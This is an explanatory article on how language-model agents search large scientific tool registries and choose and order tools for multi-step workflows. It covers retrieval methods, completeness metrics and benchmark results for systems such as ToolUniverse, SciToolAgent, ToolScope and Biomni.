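# How language models select tools for multi-step scientific workflows, and how the reliability of their choices is measured

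## Scientific tools, registries and workflows

Tool selection means choosing, from a large collection of software, the few programs that will answer a question, and running them in the right order. Scientists have always done this themselves, but since about 2023 they have also begun to delegate it to language models. A researcher types a question, and the model requests a database search, a simulation or a prediction, then uses the result to choose what to run next. A tool here is any program, database query or predictive model that a language model can run by giving its name and inputs. A registry is the full collection of tools available to the model, and the largest scientific registries now hold thousands.

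Working chemists know their software from years of use, but a language model has only a few lines of text about most tools, so its choice of tool depends heavily on that text. For well-known programs, it may also draw on its training data.

### What a model knows about a tool

A tool description gives a tool's name, its purpose and a typed list of its inputs and outputs. *ToolUniverse* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a large, mostly biomedical registry and includes one of its descriptions as printed text. The tool described searches ChEMBL, a public database of molecules and their biological activity, for molecules similar to a given one.

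| Part of the description | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | `ChEMBL_search_similar_molecules` |
| Purpose | Finds molecules similar to a given one through ChEMBL's web service |
| Input `query` | Text, required: a SMILES string, a ChEMBL identifier, or the name of a compound or drug |
| Input `similarity_threshold` | Whole number from 0 to 100; defaults to 80 |
| Input `max_results` | Whole number; defaults to 20 |

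(SMILES is a notation that writes a molecule as a line of characters. Ethanol, for instance, is CCO.)

To run the tool, the model writes the tool's name and a value for each input it sets. A separate program checks that the values have the right types, sends the request to ChEMBL and adds the reply to the model's context, the text available to the model at that moment.

ToolUniverse's standard also calls for a return schema, which describes the output's format, but the printed example has none. A case study in the same work gives some idea of the output. An agent searched for compounds similar to ML216, which inhibits a DNA-repair enzyme, and profiled five that were 72% to 78% similar. The default similarity threshold is 80%, so an agent that didn't change it would presumably have missed all five. It would have had no warning, because the call would still have been valid and returned a shorter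 list.

### The agent loop

One tool call rarely answers a research question, so the model works in a loop. A language model running in such a loop is called an agent. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the loop its standard form, in which the model writes a thought (a bit of reasoning in words), takes an action, receives an observation and repeats. At step *t* the model chooses its action based on the context *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), which is everything it has observed and done so far. Earlier systems restricted the model to a set *A* of actions on the outside world. *ReAct* enlarged the set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is all of language. An action from *L* is a thought, which changes nothing outside the model and returns no observation, but joins the context and so influences the next choice.

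The loop's gains varied by task. On a fact-checking test with access to Wikipedia, Google's PaLM model scored 60.9% with thoughts and actions together, 58.9% with actions alone and 56.3% with reasoning alone. On questions that required combining several articles, reasoning alone did slightly better than the loop (29.4% against 27.4%). Yao and colleagues examined a sample of the loop's failures on those questions and attributed 47% to faulty reasoning, including cases where the model kept repeating a step, and 23% to searches that returned nothing useful. The model struggled to recover after a useless search. These scores come from a 2022 model and are weak evidence about current ones, but an agent that has to search a large registry before doing anything else faces the same risk.

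ReAct has become the standard control loop for models that use tools by following a prompt, according to a survey by Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*. Developers have since trained models to use tools, first by having them imitate recorded examples and later by rewarding successful runs.

Chemists were early adopters of the ReAct loop. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023) describes ChemCrow, an agent built on GPT-4 that follows ReAct almost exactly. GPT-4 writes a thought, then the name of a tool and its input. Text generation pauses while a program runs the tool and returns the result under the heading "Observation". When a user asked for the synthesis of an insect repellent, ChemCrow used tools to search the literature, convert a name to SMILES and plan a reaction. It then sent the procedure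 to a robotic laboratory, which made the compound.

*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes Coscientist, an agent that wrote a protocol for a laboratory robot but got the name of one command wrong. The command belonged to a piece of hardware released after GPT-4's training data ended. Coscientist then consulted the robot's documentation and corrected the protocol, and the new version ran. An agent can repair a mistake like this because it is readily detectable, but many mistakes in science are not.

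### The Model Context Protocol

The developers of those early agents connected the tools themselves. This is laborious in research computing because every database, instrument and supercomputer has its own interface and security rules. The common solution is now the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*).

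MCP divides the work between a server, which offers tools, and a client, the application in which the model runs. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with its tools and their descriptions. The model picks a tool, and the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and inputs, then passes the result to the model. The protocol has had no sessions since its July 2026 version, so a server cannot rely on the connection to link one call to the next. If a later call needs something from an earlier one, such as the identifier of a running job, the model has to supply it. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind the protocol, reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits.

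*Experiences with Model Context Protocol Servers for Science and High Performance Computing* (Pan, Chard and colleagues, 2025) describes thin MCP servers built on top of existing research services. In one trial, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 spread an analysis of protein evolution across supercomputers at two American centers and wrote the code connecting the steps itself.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardizes how a model requests a tool, but the model must still choose which tool to request, and the protocol's error messages are of limited help with that choice. The specification defines one type of error for requests that are malformed or name a nonexistent tool, and another for calls that fail during execution, for example because a value is out of range. A well-formed request to the wrong tool triggers neither. This causes a silent error, a mistake that produces no error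 message and leaves a plausible but wrong result. Even the formal definition of success that Pan and colleagues give doesn't exclude such errors. They count a workflow as successful if the model produces a coherent plan, finds an available tool for every task in it, and runs every step with authorization and without error, so a series of unsuitable tools would meet the definition if they all ran.

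### From four tools to thousands

Coscientist had four commands: search the web, run Python code, read documentation and run an experiment. ChemCrow had 18 tools. Selecting from so few tools is not a real problem, because every description fits into the prompt and the developers can make sure that no two tools do the same job.

*SciToolAgent* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2025) brings together more than 500 tools from biology, chemistry and materials science. ToolUniverse held 2,777 tools on July 7, 2026.

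Of the registry's 2,777 tools, 2,421 (87%) are datasets, mostly different ways of querying scientific databases. Another 89 are predictive models. A further 179 are listed as "scientific packages", but the examples that Gao and colleagues give, such as `get_rdkit_info`, return information about a software library, and the agent still has to write the code that uses it. A registry of this kind therefore mostly gives an agent ways to look up information, and much of the difficulty of choosing a tool lies in telling similar sources apart. Even a registry this large may not cover every field. Gao and colleagues sort it into 20 areas, and none of them is materials science.

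Commercial products offer a similar mixture of tools on a smaller scale. Anthropic's *Claude Science (beta)*, for example, connects to more than 60 scientific databases and to models that predict molecular structure, such as Boltz-2 and OpenFold3.

This growth makes selection hard for three reasons. The first is limited space in the model's context. The ChEMBL description above takes up about 200 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text), so 2,777 similar descriptions would take up more than half a million. The context must also hold the question, the model's thoughts so far and every observation. Large registries therefore use a search to narrow down the tools before the model chooses, as ToolUniverse does with its keyword, embedding and language-model searches. The tools that the search returns are the candidates, and those whose descriptions the model can see when it chooses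 make up the menu. A tool that isn't on the menu is effectively unavailable to the model.

Tools also overlap, which Gao and colleagues name as a complication. In their case study of the DNA-repair enzyme, the agent used two tools to look up the enzyme's structure. One returned a computer prediction with an average confidence of 60.5 out of 100, and the other returned laboratory structures of the relevant part, one of them at near-atomic resolution. Both tools answer the request "get the structure of this protein", but the laboratory structures are clearly the better basis for designing a drug. The agent could identify them as better because it ran both tools. Names can overlap too, as when two MCP servers each offer a tool named `search` and the client has to tell them apart.

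The remaining reason is that tools depend on one another in ways that can't be learned from any single tool's description. One tool's output has to serve as another's input, and the two may come from different laboratories that chose their formats without considering each other's.

### An example: screening porous crystals

Metal-organic frameworks are porous crystals in which organic molecules link metal atoms into a lattice. Chemists study them for storing and separating gases. Ding and colleagues gave SciToolAgent a batch of them and asked for those that are stable above 400°C, adsorb more than 100 mg of CO₂ per gram and cost less than ¥100. The data came as CIF files, a standard format that records where the atoms sit in a crystal. Here is the tool chain, meaning the chosen tools in the order in which they run:

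1. MOFSimplify, a machine-learning model, predicts each crystal's thermal stability from its structure.
2. RASPA2, a molecular simulation program, calculates how much CO₂ the crystal adsorbs.
3. A converter turns the CIF file into a SMILES string.
4. Another converter turns the SMILES string into a CAS number, the identifier that the Chemical Abstracts Service assigns to a substance.
5. A price lookup takes the CAS number to a commercial chemical database.

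The agent then keeps the materials that pass all three tests. Ding and colleagues single out one, from the file TBAPy_Ti_Andres, as highly promising.

Steps 1, 2 and 5 follow from the wording of the question, which does not mention file formats. Steps 3 and 4 are needed only because the materials arrive as CIF files and this price tool accepts only CAS numbers. ChemCrow's price tool works from SMILES, so one conversion would have been enough with that tool. The correct chain therefore depends on the registry as well as the question, and a model that has not read what input the price tool accepts cannot work out the missing steps from chemical knowledge alone.

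The two conversions must run in the given order, before the price lookup. The stability and adsorption steps could go anywhere, although it makes sense to run a quick prediction before a slow simulation and to simulate only the crystals that are left.

SciToolAgent plans using a hand-built graph that shows which tools' outputs can serve as inputs to other tools. Ding and colleagues also gave the task to two agents without such a graph. A ReAct agent made input errors, and Reflexion, a variant that criticizes its own failed attempts and tries again, hallucinated. SciToolAgent's developers chose this single case study, so it illustrates the difficulty but doesn't show how common it is.

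The process can fail at five points: search, choice, order, inputs and interpretation. The search may miss a tool that the chain needs. A query made from the words of the question will probably find tools for stability, adsorption and price, but it may miss a converter from CIF to SMILES, which the question need not mention. The agent may choose the wrong candidate, for instance if the menu includes a second stability model that predicts whether a crystal survives the removal of solvent rather than heat. The order is wrong if the agent calls the price lookup before it has a CAS number, though that mistake, at least, is likely to produce an error message.

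Wrong inputs are harder to notice. How much CO₂ a crystal adsorbs depends on temperature and pressure. RASPA2 needs both, but the question gives neither, so the agent has to supply them. A material can adsorb more than 100 mg/g at high pressure and far less at atmospheric pressure. The conversions are also risky. A SMILES string normally describes a single molecule, while a framework is a repeating lattice. If a converter kept only the organic part, the lookup would search for the price of an ingredient instead of the framework. Bran and colleagues wrote of ChemCrow in 2023 that a tool is useless if the agent feeds it "garbage inputs", and that inaccurate outputs can in turn lead the agent to wrong conclusions.

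An agent can still misinterpret results when every tool has run correctly. The lookup may return ¥90 for a tenth of a gram of one material and ¥300 for a kilogram of another, and an agent that compares these prices with the ¥100 limit without adjusting for quantity will keep the wrong material. MOFSimplify's output is a prediction, so if the final answer simply lists the crystal as stable above 400°C, readers may assume that its stability was measured experimentally.

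## Finding candidate tools in a large registry

An agent that searches a large registry writes a query and gets back a ranked list of candidates, often only five or ten. ToolUniverse's search module, the Tool Finder, can produce this list by matching words, comparing meanings, or having a language model read the descriptions.

### Keyword search

The input is a request in ordinary language. The Tool Finder splits it into words, drops more than 45 very common ones, and trims the rest to their stems with 20 suffix rules, so that "predicts" and "predicting" count as the same word. It also keeps pairs and triples of neighboring words, which lets "thermal stability" match as a phrase. Every tool description has gone through the same treatment in advance. Each term that the request shares with a description then adds to that tool's score:

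score = TF × IDF × log(1 + QF)

TF (term frequency) is how often the term occurs in the description, and QF is how often it occurs in the request. IDF (inverse document frequency) measures how rare the term is across the registry. It is usually calculated as log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of descriptions and *n* is the number that contain the term. Among 2,777 tools, a word in 1,000 descriptions has an IDF of about 1.0 and a word in ten has an IDF of about 5.6, so rare words affect the ranking most. Gao and colleagues also add bonuses that depend on where the match occurs, with the largest for a match in the tool's name.

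The search returns a list of tools ranked by score. It takes little compute because it needs no machine-learning model, but it fails when the request and the description use different words. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (Saha, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) gives an example from PayPal's registry of 2,000 tools, where a keyword search missed the right tool because it was listed under a different product name. A chemist who asks about "gas uptake" has the same problem if the description only mentions "adsorption", and the name bonus doesn't help if the program is called RASPA2.

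### Embedding search

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The Tool Finder uses GTE-Qwen2-1.5B, a fairly small embedding model, which Gao and colleagues trained further on pairs of synthetic requests and reworded tool descriptions. The model converts every description into a vector **d** ahead of time. When a request arrives, the model converts it into a vector **q**, and the search ranks the tools by cosine similarity:

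cos(**q**, **d**) = (**q** · **d**) / (‖**q**‖ ‖**d**‖)

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they have little in common. The output is again a ranked list, and each search requires one run of the embedding model plus some arithmetic. In *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models*, Mudunuri, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured about 90 milliseconds per search over 121 tools.

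Searching by meaning lets a query for "gas uptake" find a tool described with the word "adsorption", but it has trouble separating tools that have similar descriptions and different functions. In the test by Mudunuri and colleagues, the search did worst on file operations, where the descriptions for reading, writing and copying a file resemble one another. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Language to Action*, point out that an MCP server whose description matches a task perfectly can still be unusable because its programming language, environment or interface doesn't fit.

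Many systems therefore add the keyword and embedding scores together. In a small in-house test at PayPal, combined search put a relevant tool in the top five for 43 of 45 queries. Some systems then pass the leading candidates to a cross-encoder, a model that reads the request and one tool description together and scores the pair. This is slower than comparing stored vectors, so the cross-encoder is used only to reorder a short list.

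### A language model as the search engine

The Tool Finder can also give a language model the request and the descriptions of a set of tools, and ask it which tools would do the job and in what order. Only this method can identify a step that the request implies but doesn't mention. Processing the whole registry for every search would take far too much compute, so an earlier step has to narrow the set, and that step may drop a tool the task needs.

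AnyTool, a 2024 system, gets around the limit by letting language-model agents browse the registry category by category. Zhang (2026), in *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, ran it on requests involving everyday apps and measured a median of 31 model calls, about 100,000 tokens and five minutes per request. AnyTool returned an incomplete set of tools for 241 requests. In 162 of them, the main cause was that it stopped searching once it found the tool named in the request, and so missed the tools that supply that tool's inputs.

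Gao and colleagues write that they benchmarked all three search methods, tried a range of embedding models and added the strong ones as options, but they publish no scores from the comparison, so readers can't tell which method works best on ToolUniverse's own tools. The supplement gives only end-to-end results. On 60 database questions from the biology benchmark LAB-Bench, for instance, access to ToolUniverse raised a Claude Code agent's accuracy from 56.7% to 78.3%. The agent evidently found useful tools fairly often, but it's impossible to tell from the score how many it missed or which search method was responsible for the gain.

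### Precision, recall and complete sets

Suppose a search for the porous-crystal question returns ten tools. Among them are the stability model, the adsorption simulator and the price lookup, but neither of the two format converters. Let *R* be the set of tools the task needs and *L*ₖ the first *k* results. Then:

precision at *k* = |*R* ∩ *L*ₖ| / *k*

recall at *k* = |*R* ∩ *L*ₖ| / |*R*|

Precision at 10 is 3/10, or 30%, because three of the ten results are needed tools. Recall at 10 is 3/5, or 60%, because the search found three of the five needed tools. Researchers also use two measures that score each query as pass or fail. The hit rate is the share of queries for which the results include at least one needed tool, and completeness is the share for which they include all of them. The crystal search counts as a hit but is not complete, because it missed two needed tools.

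Completeness matters most for a workflow, because one missing converter breaks the chain. It is also much harder to achieve than good recall. If a task needs four tools and the search finds each with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it finds all four with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. To find all four 90% of the time, it would have to find each one 97.4% of the time. In practice, complete sets are somewhat more common than this calculation implies, because misses tend to occur together. A search that misses one converter will probably miss the other.

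A weak search can look excellent on some measures. Mudunuri and colleagues emphasize a hit rate of 97.1% for the top three results, but recall for those results was 59.6%, rising to 90.6% with ten results. Their precision and recall figures imply that a typical query had about three relevant tools, so finding at least one, which counts as a hit, was easy. The figures are best treated as approximate, because precision and hit rate should be identical when the search returns a single result, and the paper gives 92.1% for one and 85.0% for the other.

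Overall scores on ToolRet, a widely used benchmark with 7,961 queries and more than 44,000 tools, also hide the same difficulty because 55% of the queries need only one tool. Zhang separated the queries by the number of tools they need. Five search methods put the right tool in the top ten for 58% to 67% of the single-tool queries, but they returned the full set for only 8% to 17% of the queries that needed four or more. A plain embedding model did best on single-tool queries but fell behind on queries that needed two or three, so a laboratory that chose a search method by its overall score could easily choose the wrong one for workflows.

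Zhang then compared search methods on two tests in which nearly every task needs several tools. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, and its queries need a median of six tools out of 456. MCP-Bench has 257 tools from real MCP servers. The methods included BM25, a standard keyword score that refines TF-IDF, and COLT, a retriever designed to return complete sets of tools. Zhang trained COLT on 75 to 90 example queries for each test.

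| Search method | AppWorld: recall at 16 | AppWorld: complete at 16 | MCP-Bench: recall at 16 | MCP-Bench: complete at 16 | Model calls per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 18.8% | 0% | 39.5% | 12.6% | 0 |
| Embedding search | 19.0% | 2.0% | 67.6% | 27.2% | 0 |
| Question split into steps, then embedding search | 41.7% | 3.5% | 77.6% | 35.9% | 1 |
| AnyTool | 75.7% | 30.1% | 78.3% | 39.8% | 31 to 38 |
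| COLT | 70.2% | 32.8% | 88.7% | 58.3% | 0 |

Even the best methods returned a complete set for only about a third of the AppWorld queries. To reach that level, AnyTool needed dozens of model calls, and COLT needed labelled examples from the same registry, which a new scientific registry is unlikely to have. On AppWorld, 58% of the tools COLT missed ranked between 17th and 50th, so a longer list would have recovered many of them. In *Tools Are Not Islands*, Hong, Dong and colleagues (2026) also propose a retriever that predicts a whole set of tools at once. Zhang's version of it did not return a complete set for any AppWorld query, but it left out part of the original training method, so the result is weak evidence about the full system.

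Zhang gave an agent COLT's top 16 tools for each of 60 AppWorld tasks. The agent succeeded on all 21 tasks where these included every tool the task needed, but on only 2 of the other 39. To check whether those 39 tasks were harder, Zhang repeated them with exactly the right tools, and the agent succeeded on 26. Missing tools therefore explain most of the failures, though task difficulty explains some.

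Zhang used small embedding models, and better ones exist. In *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents*, Partee, Stevens and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial search system built by their company, Arcade. It combines keyword and embedding scores, then reorders the results with a cross-encoder. On ToolRet, its first ten results included every required tool for 45.2% of queries, compared with 28.8% for BM25. This is a large improvement, but more than half of the queries were still missing a required tool, even though most need only one. Scores from different teams are hard to compare, since the same embedding model scored noticeably higher in Arcade's test setup than in the published results.

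*Tool Retrieval Bridge* (2026) argues that benchmark instructions are more precise than what people type, so real requests may be harder than the benchmarks suggest. It proposes a model that rewrites vague requests before the search. But scores can also be too low, because a benchmark that lists one correct tool counts an equally good alternative as a miss. None of these benchmarks focuses on a scientific registry, so their scores are only a rough guide to how well an agent would find tools for chemistry or biology.

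### Tools that the question does not mention

A search worded like the crystal question will probably miss the two format converters. A better embedding model would not help much, because the question and the converters' descriptions are about different things. A large registry also contains many tools that resemble the question, such as other stability models and price lists, and these fill the top search results.

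*ToolRerank* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of this crowding. A user wanted an analysis of a website's loading speed and a QR code for its address. Seven interchangeable QR-code tools took ranks 2 to 8 and pushed the analysis tool down to rank 9, so an agent shown only the top five tools would not have seen it. When Zheng and colleagues kept only three of the QR-code tools, the analysis tool rose to rank 5.

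The converter problem also arises in biology, because databases identify the same thing in different ways. In one of ToolUniverse's case studies, an agent investigating the gene BLM first had to look up the gene's identifier, ENSG00000197299, because the tools for disease links and chemical probes take that identifier as input. Such dependencies are also common in business software. Partee and colleagues found that 504 of the 1,181 tools in Arcade's own toolkits need an identifier that only an earlier call can supply.

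One remedy is to have a language model split the question into steps and search for each step separately. This deals with crowding, since the QR-code tools then compete only with one another, but it helps less with converters. In Zhang's AppWorld test, splitting the question raised recall from 19.0% to 41.7%, but completeness only from 2.0% to 3.5%. About half of the tools still missing supply inputs to tools the search had already found. The model misses these steps because it splits the question according to its wording, which doesn't mention them.

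Partee and colleagues found the same weakness in a system with a much stronger ranking. In 304 of 327 test sessions, the agent's first search returned every tool the workflow required. In the other 23 sessions, the first search missed 24 required calls. They attribute only one of these misses to the ranking and most of them to how the agent had divided up the task.

### Searching again during the work

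An agent can find the converters if it searches, reads what it gets, and searches again:

1. A search for "look up the price of a material" returns the price tool, whose description asks for a CAS number.
2. A search for "convert a structure to a CAS number" returns a converter, whose description asks for a SMILES string.
3. A search for "convert a CIF file to SMILES" returns the remaining tool.

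Each query is now so specific that even a keyword search would probably succeed. The agent needed the result of the first query to write the second.

*Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026) turns this into a fixed procedure. Each request states a goal, the available inputs, the required output and the field. Repeated searches skip the tools the agent already has, so new ones come up. The procedure works best if descriptions state what a tool returns, but many don't. Zhang found that none of the 257 tools in MCP-Bench declares its output format. SciToolAgent's graph of inputs and outputs can supply the missing links without further searches, if someone has built it.

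Repeated searching increases the amount of input text because the model processes the conversation again after each search. Partee and colleagues compared their system with a fixed list of 100 tools. Workflows with one search used a median of 28% less input text than the fixed list, while those with three searches used 32% more. The crystal chain needs about three searches. In research, where the next step may be a simulation that takes hours, the extra input is minor if it produces a complete chain.

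In *TxAgent*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe an early scientific agent that searched in this way to answer questions about drug treatments. ToolUniverse had 211 tools when they built it. The agent called its retriever, ToolRAG, as one of its tools. When asked for protein targets linked to breast cancer, TxAgent looked up the disease's identifier, searched for tools that map a disease to its targets, picked one from the results and ran it.

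Training ToolRAG posed a circular problem. The retriever needed examples of good searches, and good searches required a retriever. The team started with reference material that already indicated which tools each question needed, and had GPT-4o write worked solutions with them. From these solutions they extracted pairs of a request *r* and the description *d*⁺ of the tool that met it. They trained the retriever on the pairs, used it to find tools for new solutions, and repeated the process. The training minimized a standard ranking loss:

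loss = −log [ exp(*s*(*r*, *d*⁺)) / Σⱼ exp(*s*(*r*, *d*ⱼ)) ]

Here *s* is the similarity of the two embeddings, and the sum runs over all the descriptions in a training batch. The loss is low when the request is closer to its own tool's description than to the others in the batch. But a tool that would have done the job equally well counts as a wrong answer if it belongs to another request in the batch, which is a problem in a registry full of overlapping databases.

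### Discovery on demand

Agents can now search for their own tools without a specially trained model. MCP-Zero, which Fei, Zheng and Feng released in 2025, has an ordinary language model write a request for each tool it needs, naming a type of server and an operation. A matching program picks the five closest servers and returns three tools per request. In Zhang's AppWorld test, the model typically wrote only one request, so it received three tools for a task that needed about six. It completed none of the queries. Zhang allowed only one round of requests before the work began, so the result doesn't show what an agent could do if it requested more tools while working.

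Partee and colleagues survey commercial products that now offer similar features. Anthropic and OpenAI provide "deferred loading", in which the application still sends every description with each request, but a description enters the model's context only after a search finds it. Microsoft's version gives the agent one tool for searching and another for running what it finds. Arcade's works in much the same way, and its agent starts with four tool descriptions totaling 993 tokens, instead of about 1.76 million tokens for the full registry of some 8,200 tools.

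Most of the published evidence for these products concerns how much text they save. Anthropic reports that tool search cuts the text used for tool descriptions by more than 85%, but this figure doesn't measure whether the search returns the right tools. Partee and colleagues found no published evaluation of OpenAI's feature or of a similar one from Amazon.

How well discovery on demand works also depends on the model. Zhang cites GatewayBench, a 2026 test of services that connect agents to MCP servers. Replacing GPT-5.4 with the older GPT-5.1 lowered task success by an average of 37.6 points where the agent had to discover tools, and by 11.9 points where it was given them all at the start. Zhang's own experiments used DeepSeek-V3.2, so the strongest current models may well get better results than those in the table above.

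### Merging redundant tools

Another way to reduce crowding is to remove duplicate tools before anyone searches the registry. *ToolScope*, by Liu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), does this automatically. It computes an embedding for every tool and picks out pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.82. GPT-4o then judges whether the two tools in each pair do the same job. The system links the matching pairs into groups, and GPT-4o checks each group and splits it if necessary. The system then replaces each final group with a single tool that has a newly written description.

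The second half of ToolScope is a search that splits a request into parts, retrieves candidate tools for each part by embedding, and reorders the top 50 with a cross-encoder. The best tool for each part is guaranteed a place on the list, and the next-best tools fill the remaining places. Liu and colleagues designed the search to mix in keyword scores, but found that embeddings alone worked best.

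They tested the system with three language models on three benchmarks of general-purpose tools, and scored how often the model chose exactly the right set. The abstract reports gains of 8.38% to 38.6%. Those headline gains are over BM25, and ordinary embedding search is the more demanding comparison. The results for GPT-4o are:

| Benchmark | BM25 | Embedding search | ToolScope | Gain over BM25 | Gain over embedding search |
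|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seal-Tools (4,076 tools) | 54.4% | 54.8% | 89.0% | 34.6 points | 34.2 points |
| BFCL (400 tools) | 85.0% | 88.8% | 93.8% | 8.8 points | 5.0 points |
| UltraTool (1,885 tools) | 36.6% | 67.3% | 75.2% | 38.6 points | 7.9 points |

ToolScope's largest headline gain, on UltraTool, falls to 7.9 points when the baseline is embedding search. Only the Seal-Tools gain stays large, and merging may not be the main reason for it, since merging removed only 2.1% of the tools in that benchmark. With 30 candidates, reordering alone raised GPT-4o's score from 69.4% to 91.2%, merging alone raised it to 91.8%, and both together raised it to 93.1%, so either one gives nearly all of the improvement. ToolShed, an earlier retriever, had higher recall than ToolScope in the top ten on Seal-Tools (96.5% against 93.5%) but is not included in the main comparison.

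Merging tools also changes the test. Liu and colleagues had to update the answer key to match the merged tools, so a model no longer loses a point for choosing the "wrong" one of two near-duplicates. This is fair if the tools are interchangeable, but scientific tools often only look interchangeable. For instance, an automatic merger that treated ToolUniverse's two protein-structure tools as duplicates would erase the difference between a predicted structure and a measured one. Liu and colleagues advise against using ToolScope where choosing the wrong tool could do serious harm, as in medicine.

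### Rewriting tool descriptions

Since every search method relies on the descriptions, improving them should improve the results. ToolUniverse does this with its Tool Optimizer module, which generates test inputs for a tool, runs the tool on them, compares the outputs with the description, and rewrites the description to match. A language model then grades the new text from 0 to 10 on six qualities, including clarity, accuracy and completeness. The cycle typically stops at a score of 8, or after three rounds by default.

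Running the tool is valuable because it can reveal an input format or a limit that the original author forgot to mention. The grade is weaker evidence because it measures how highly a model rates the text, and Gao and colleagues do not report testing whether the rewritten descriptions make tools easier to find. *A Joint Optimization Framework for Enhancing Efficiency of Tool Utilization* rewrites the agent's instructions together with the tool descriptions. Its agents worked more efficiently on two benchmarks without becoming less effective, but this result is not direct evidence about search.

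Well-written documentation may matter less than one would expect. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the documentation of each tool in their benchmarks, and ToolScope still chose correctly for 95.0% of the Seal-Tools queries that involved poorly documented tools. For a scientific registry, it is probably more useful to state plainly what each tool accepts and returns. An agent looking for a tool to convert SMILES to a CAS number needs the tool's description to contain both terms.

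## Choosing a small set from the candidates

A search of the registry returns candidates, and the model then has to decide which of them the task needs. *ToolSearcher* (2026) states this as a formal problem. Given a question *q*, a registry *T* and a search engine *R*, a model with parameters θ should find the set of tools *S* that maximizes

*P*θ(*S* | *q*, *T*, *R*)

The formula scores whole sets instead of single tools, which suits workflows because their tools depend on one another. But the probability comes from the model, so the most probable set may not be correct.

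### From the question to the tools

Most research questions name no tools. Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić (2026), in *HeurekaBench*, give an example from single-cell biology, which measures the activity of genes one cell at a time. How does the expression of cytokines (signaling proteins) change in aging muscle? To answer this from a table of gene counts, an agent has to work out the operations for itself, roughly as follows:

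1. Remove damaged cells and correct for differences in measurement.
2. Label each remaining cell with its type.
3. Compare the cytokine genes in young and old muscle within each cell type.
4. Check which differences are larger than chance would produce.

The model then needs a tool for each operation. A suitable tool does the right job, accepts the available data and covers the specific case. For the second operation, a program that labels cells from microscope images does the right job but can't read a table of gene counts. A program trained only on blood cells can read the table but has no labels for muscle cells.

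The language model usually does this matching itself, without a separate algorithm. It reads the question and the descriptions, then writes its choice. *BioRAG* (2024), an early system for biological questions, divided the work into four prompts. The model first picked from a list of described search methods, then rewrote the question to fit the chosen method's required input, ran the search, and answered yes or no on whether the results were sufficient.

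### Choosing once, before the plan

Biomni, a biomedical agent from 2025, selects what it will use before it starts work. Panigrahi and colleagues describe it as a collection of 150 specialized tools, 59 databases and 105 software packages, together with an agent that plans an analysis and writes code to carry it out. According to *BioDyad* (2026), which reuses the collection, the tools perform tasks such as sequence analysis and cell-type annotation, and the data include gene-expression profiles and disease associations.

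When a task arrives, a language model picks the tools, databases and packages that look relevant before the planner writes its first plan. It does this so that the planner doesn't have to consider all 314 resources, most of which are irrelevant to the question. A collection this small hardly needs a search engine, because current models can read all the descriptions in a single prompt. If each were as long as the ChEMBL description (about 200 tokens), all 314 would total about 63,000 tokens.

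The weakness of this design is that the selector chooses tools before any results are available. For example, it may leave out a labelling tool on the assumption that the dataset already has cell-type labels. If the dataset turns out to have none, the planner has to do without the tool or write its own, unless the selector runs again.

Panigrahi and colleagues tested how much the selector contributes. Their benchmark takes its questions from recent papers in *Nature* and *Cell*. Language models extracted ten findings from each of 22 papers and assembled code to reproduce them. Human reviewers ran the code and could reproduce 41 findings from 13 papers, which became 50 open questions and 50 multiple-choice questions. For an open question, the agent gets the dataset and writes an answer. A model judge, GPT-4o, grades the answer from 1 to 5 by splitting it and the published answer into single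 facts and comparing them. For 23 of the 25 answers checked, the judge's score was within one point of the most common score from 11 human experts.

The selector test used 12 additional questions that call for specialized programs, such as CellPhoneDB, which infers signals between cells. These questions come from findings that the reviewers could not reproduce, because the model that wrote the code had made up how the programs work or what they return. The expected answers therefore rest on the papers alone. Biomni answered the questions three times with the selector and three times without it:

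| Model running Biomni | With selector | Without selector | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.15 ± 0.09 | 1.56 ± 0.22 | −0.59 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 1.92 ± 0.13 | 1.80 ± 0.07 | −0.12 |

The numbers support a significant drop only for GPT-OSS, although Panigrahi and colleagues call the drop significant for both models. Qwen's drop of 0.12 is about the size of its variation from run to run. If the ± figures are standard deviations, GPT-OSS's drop is about 4.3 times its standard error and Qwen's about 1.4 times.

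Even the larger drop is uncertain, because running the same 12 questions three times shows how much the agent varies between runs, not how it would do on other questions. Two questions falling from 5 to 1 would lower the average by 0.67, which is more than the whole effect. The benchmark also scores only the final answer, so it doesn't show whether the agent chose worse tools without the selector. The team deliberately picked two fairly weak open-weight models, and a stronger model might do better with the full set of tools. The result gives some evidence that a selector helps, but very little about the size of the benefit.

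### Choosing anew at each step

*An AI agent for treatment reasoning over a biomedical tool universe* (Gao, Noori and colleagues, 2026) describes ATHENA-R1, an agent with 212 biomedical tools for answering questions about drug treatment. At each step, it decides what information is still missing and picks one or more tools to supply it.

In one example, ATHENA-R1 was comparing treatments for a 77-year-old man with diabetes and early kidney disease who takes metformin and two blood-pressure drugs. A clinician asked whether lactic acidosis, a rare complication of metformin, was a serious risk given the man's kidney function, and the agent made further tool calls to find out. If it had selected its tools only at the start, it might well have left out the ones needed for that question. *BioDyad* uses Biomni's collection in a similar way, checking the descriptions again for each solution it develops,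 because the relevant resources depend on the solution.

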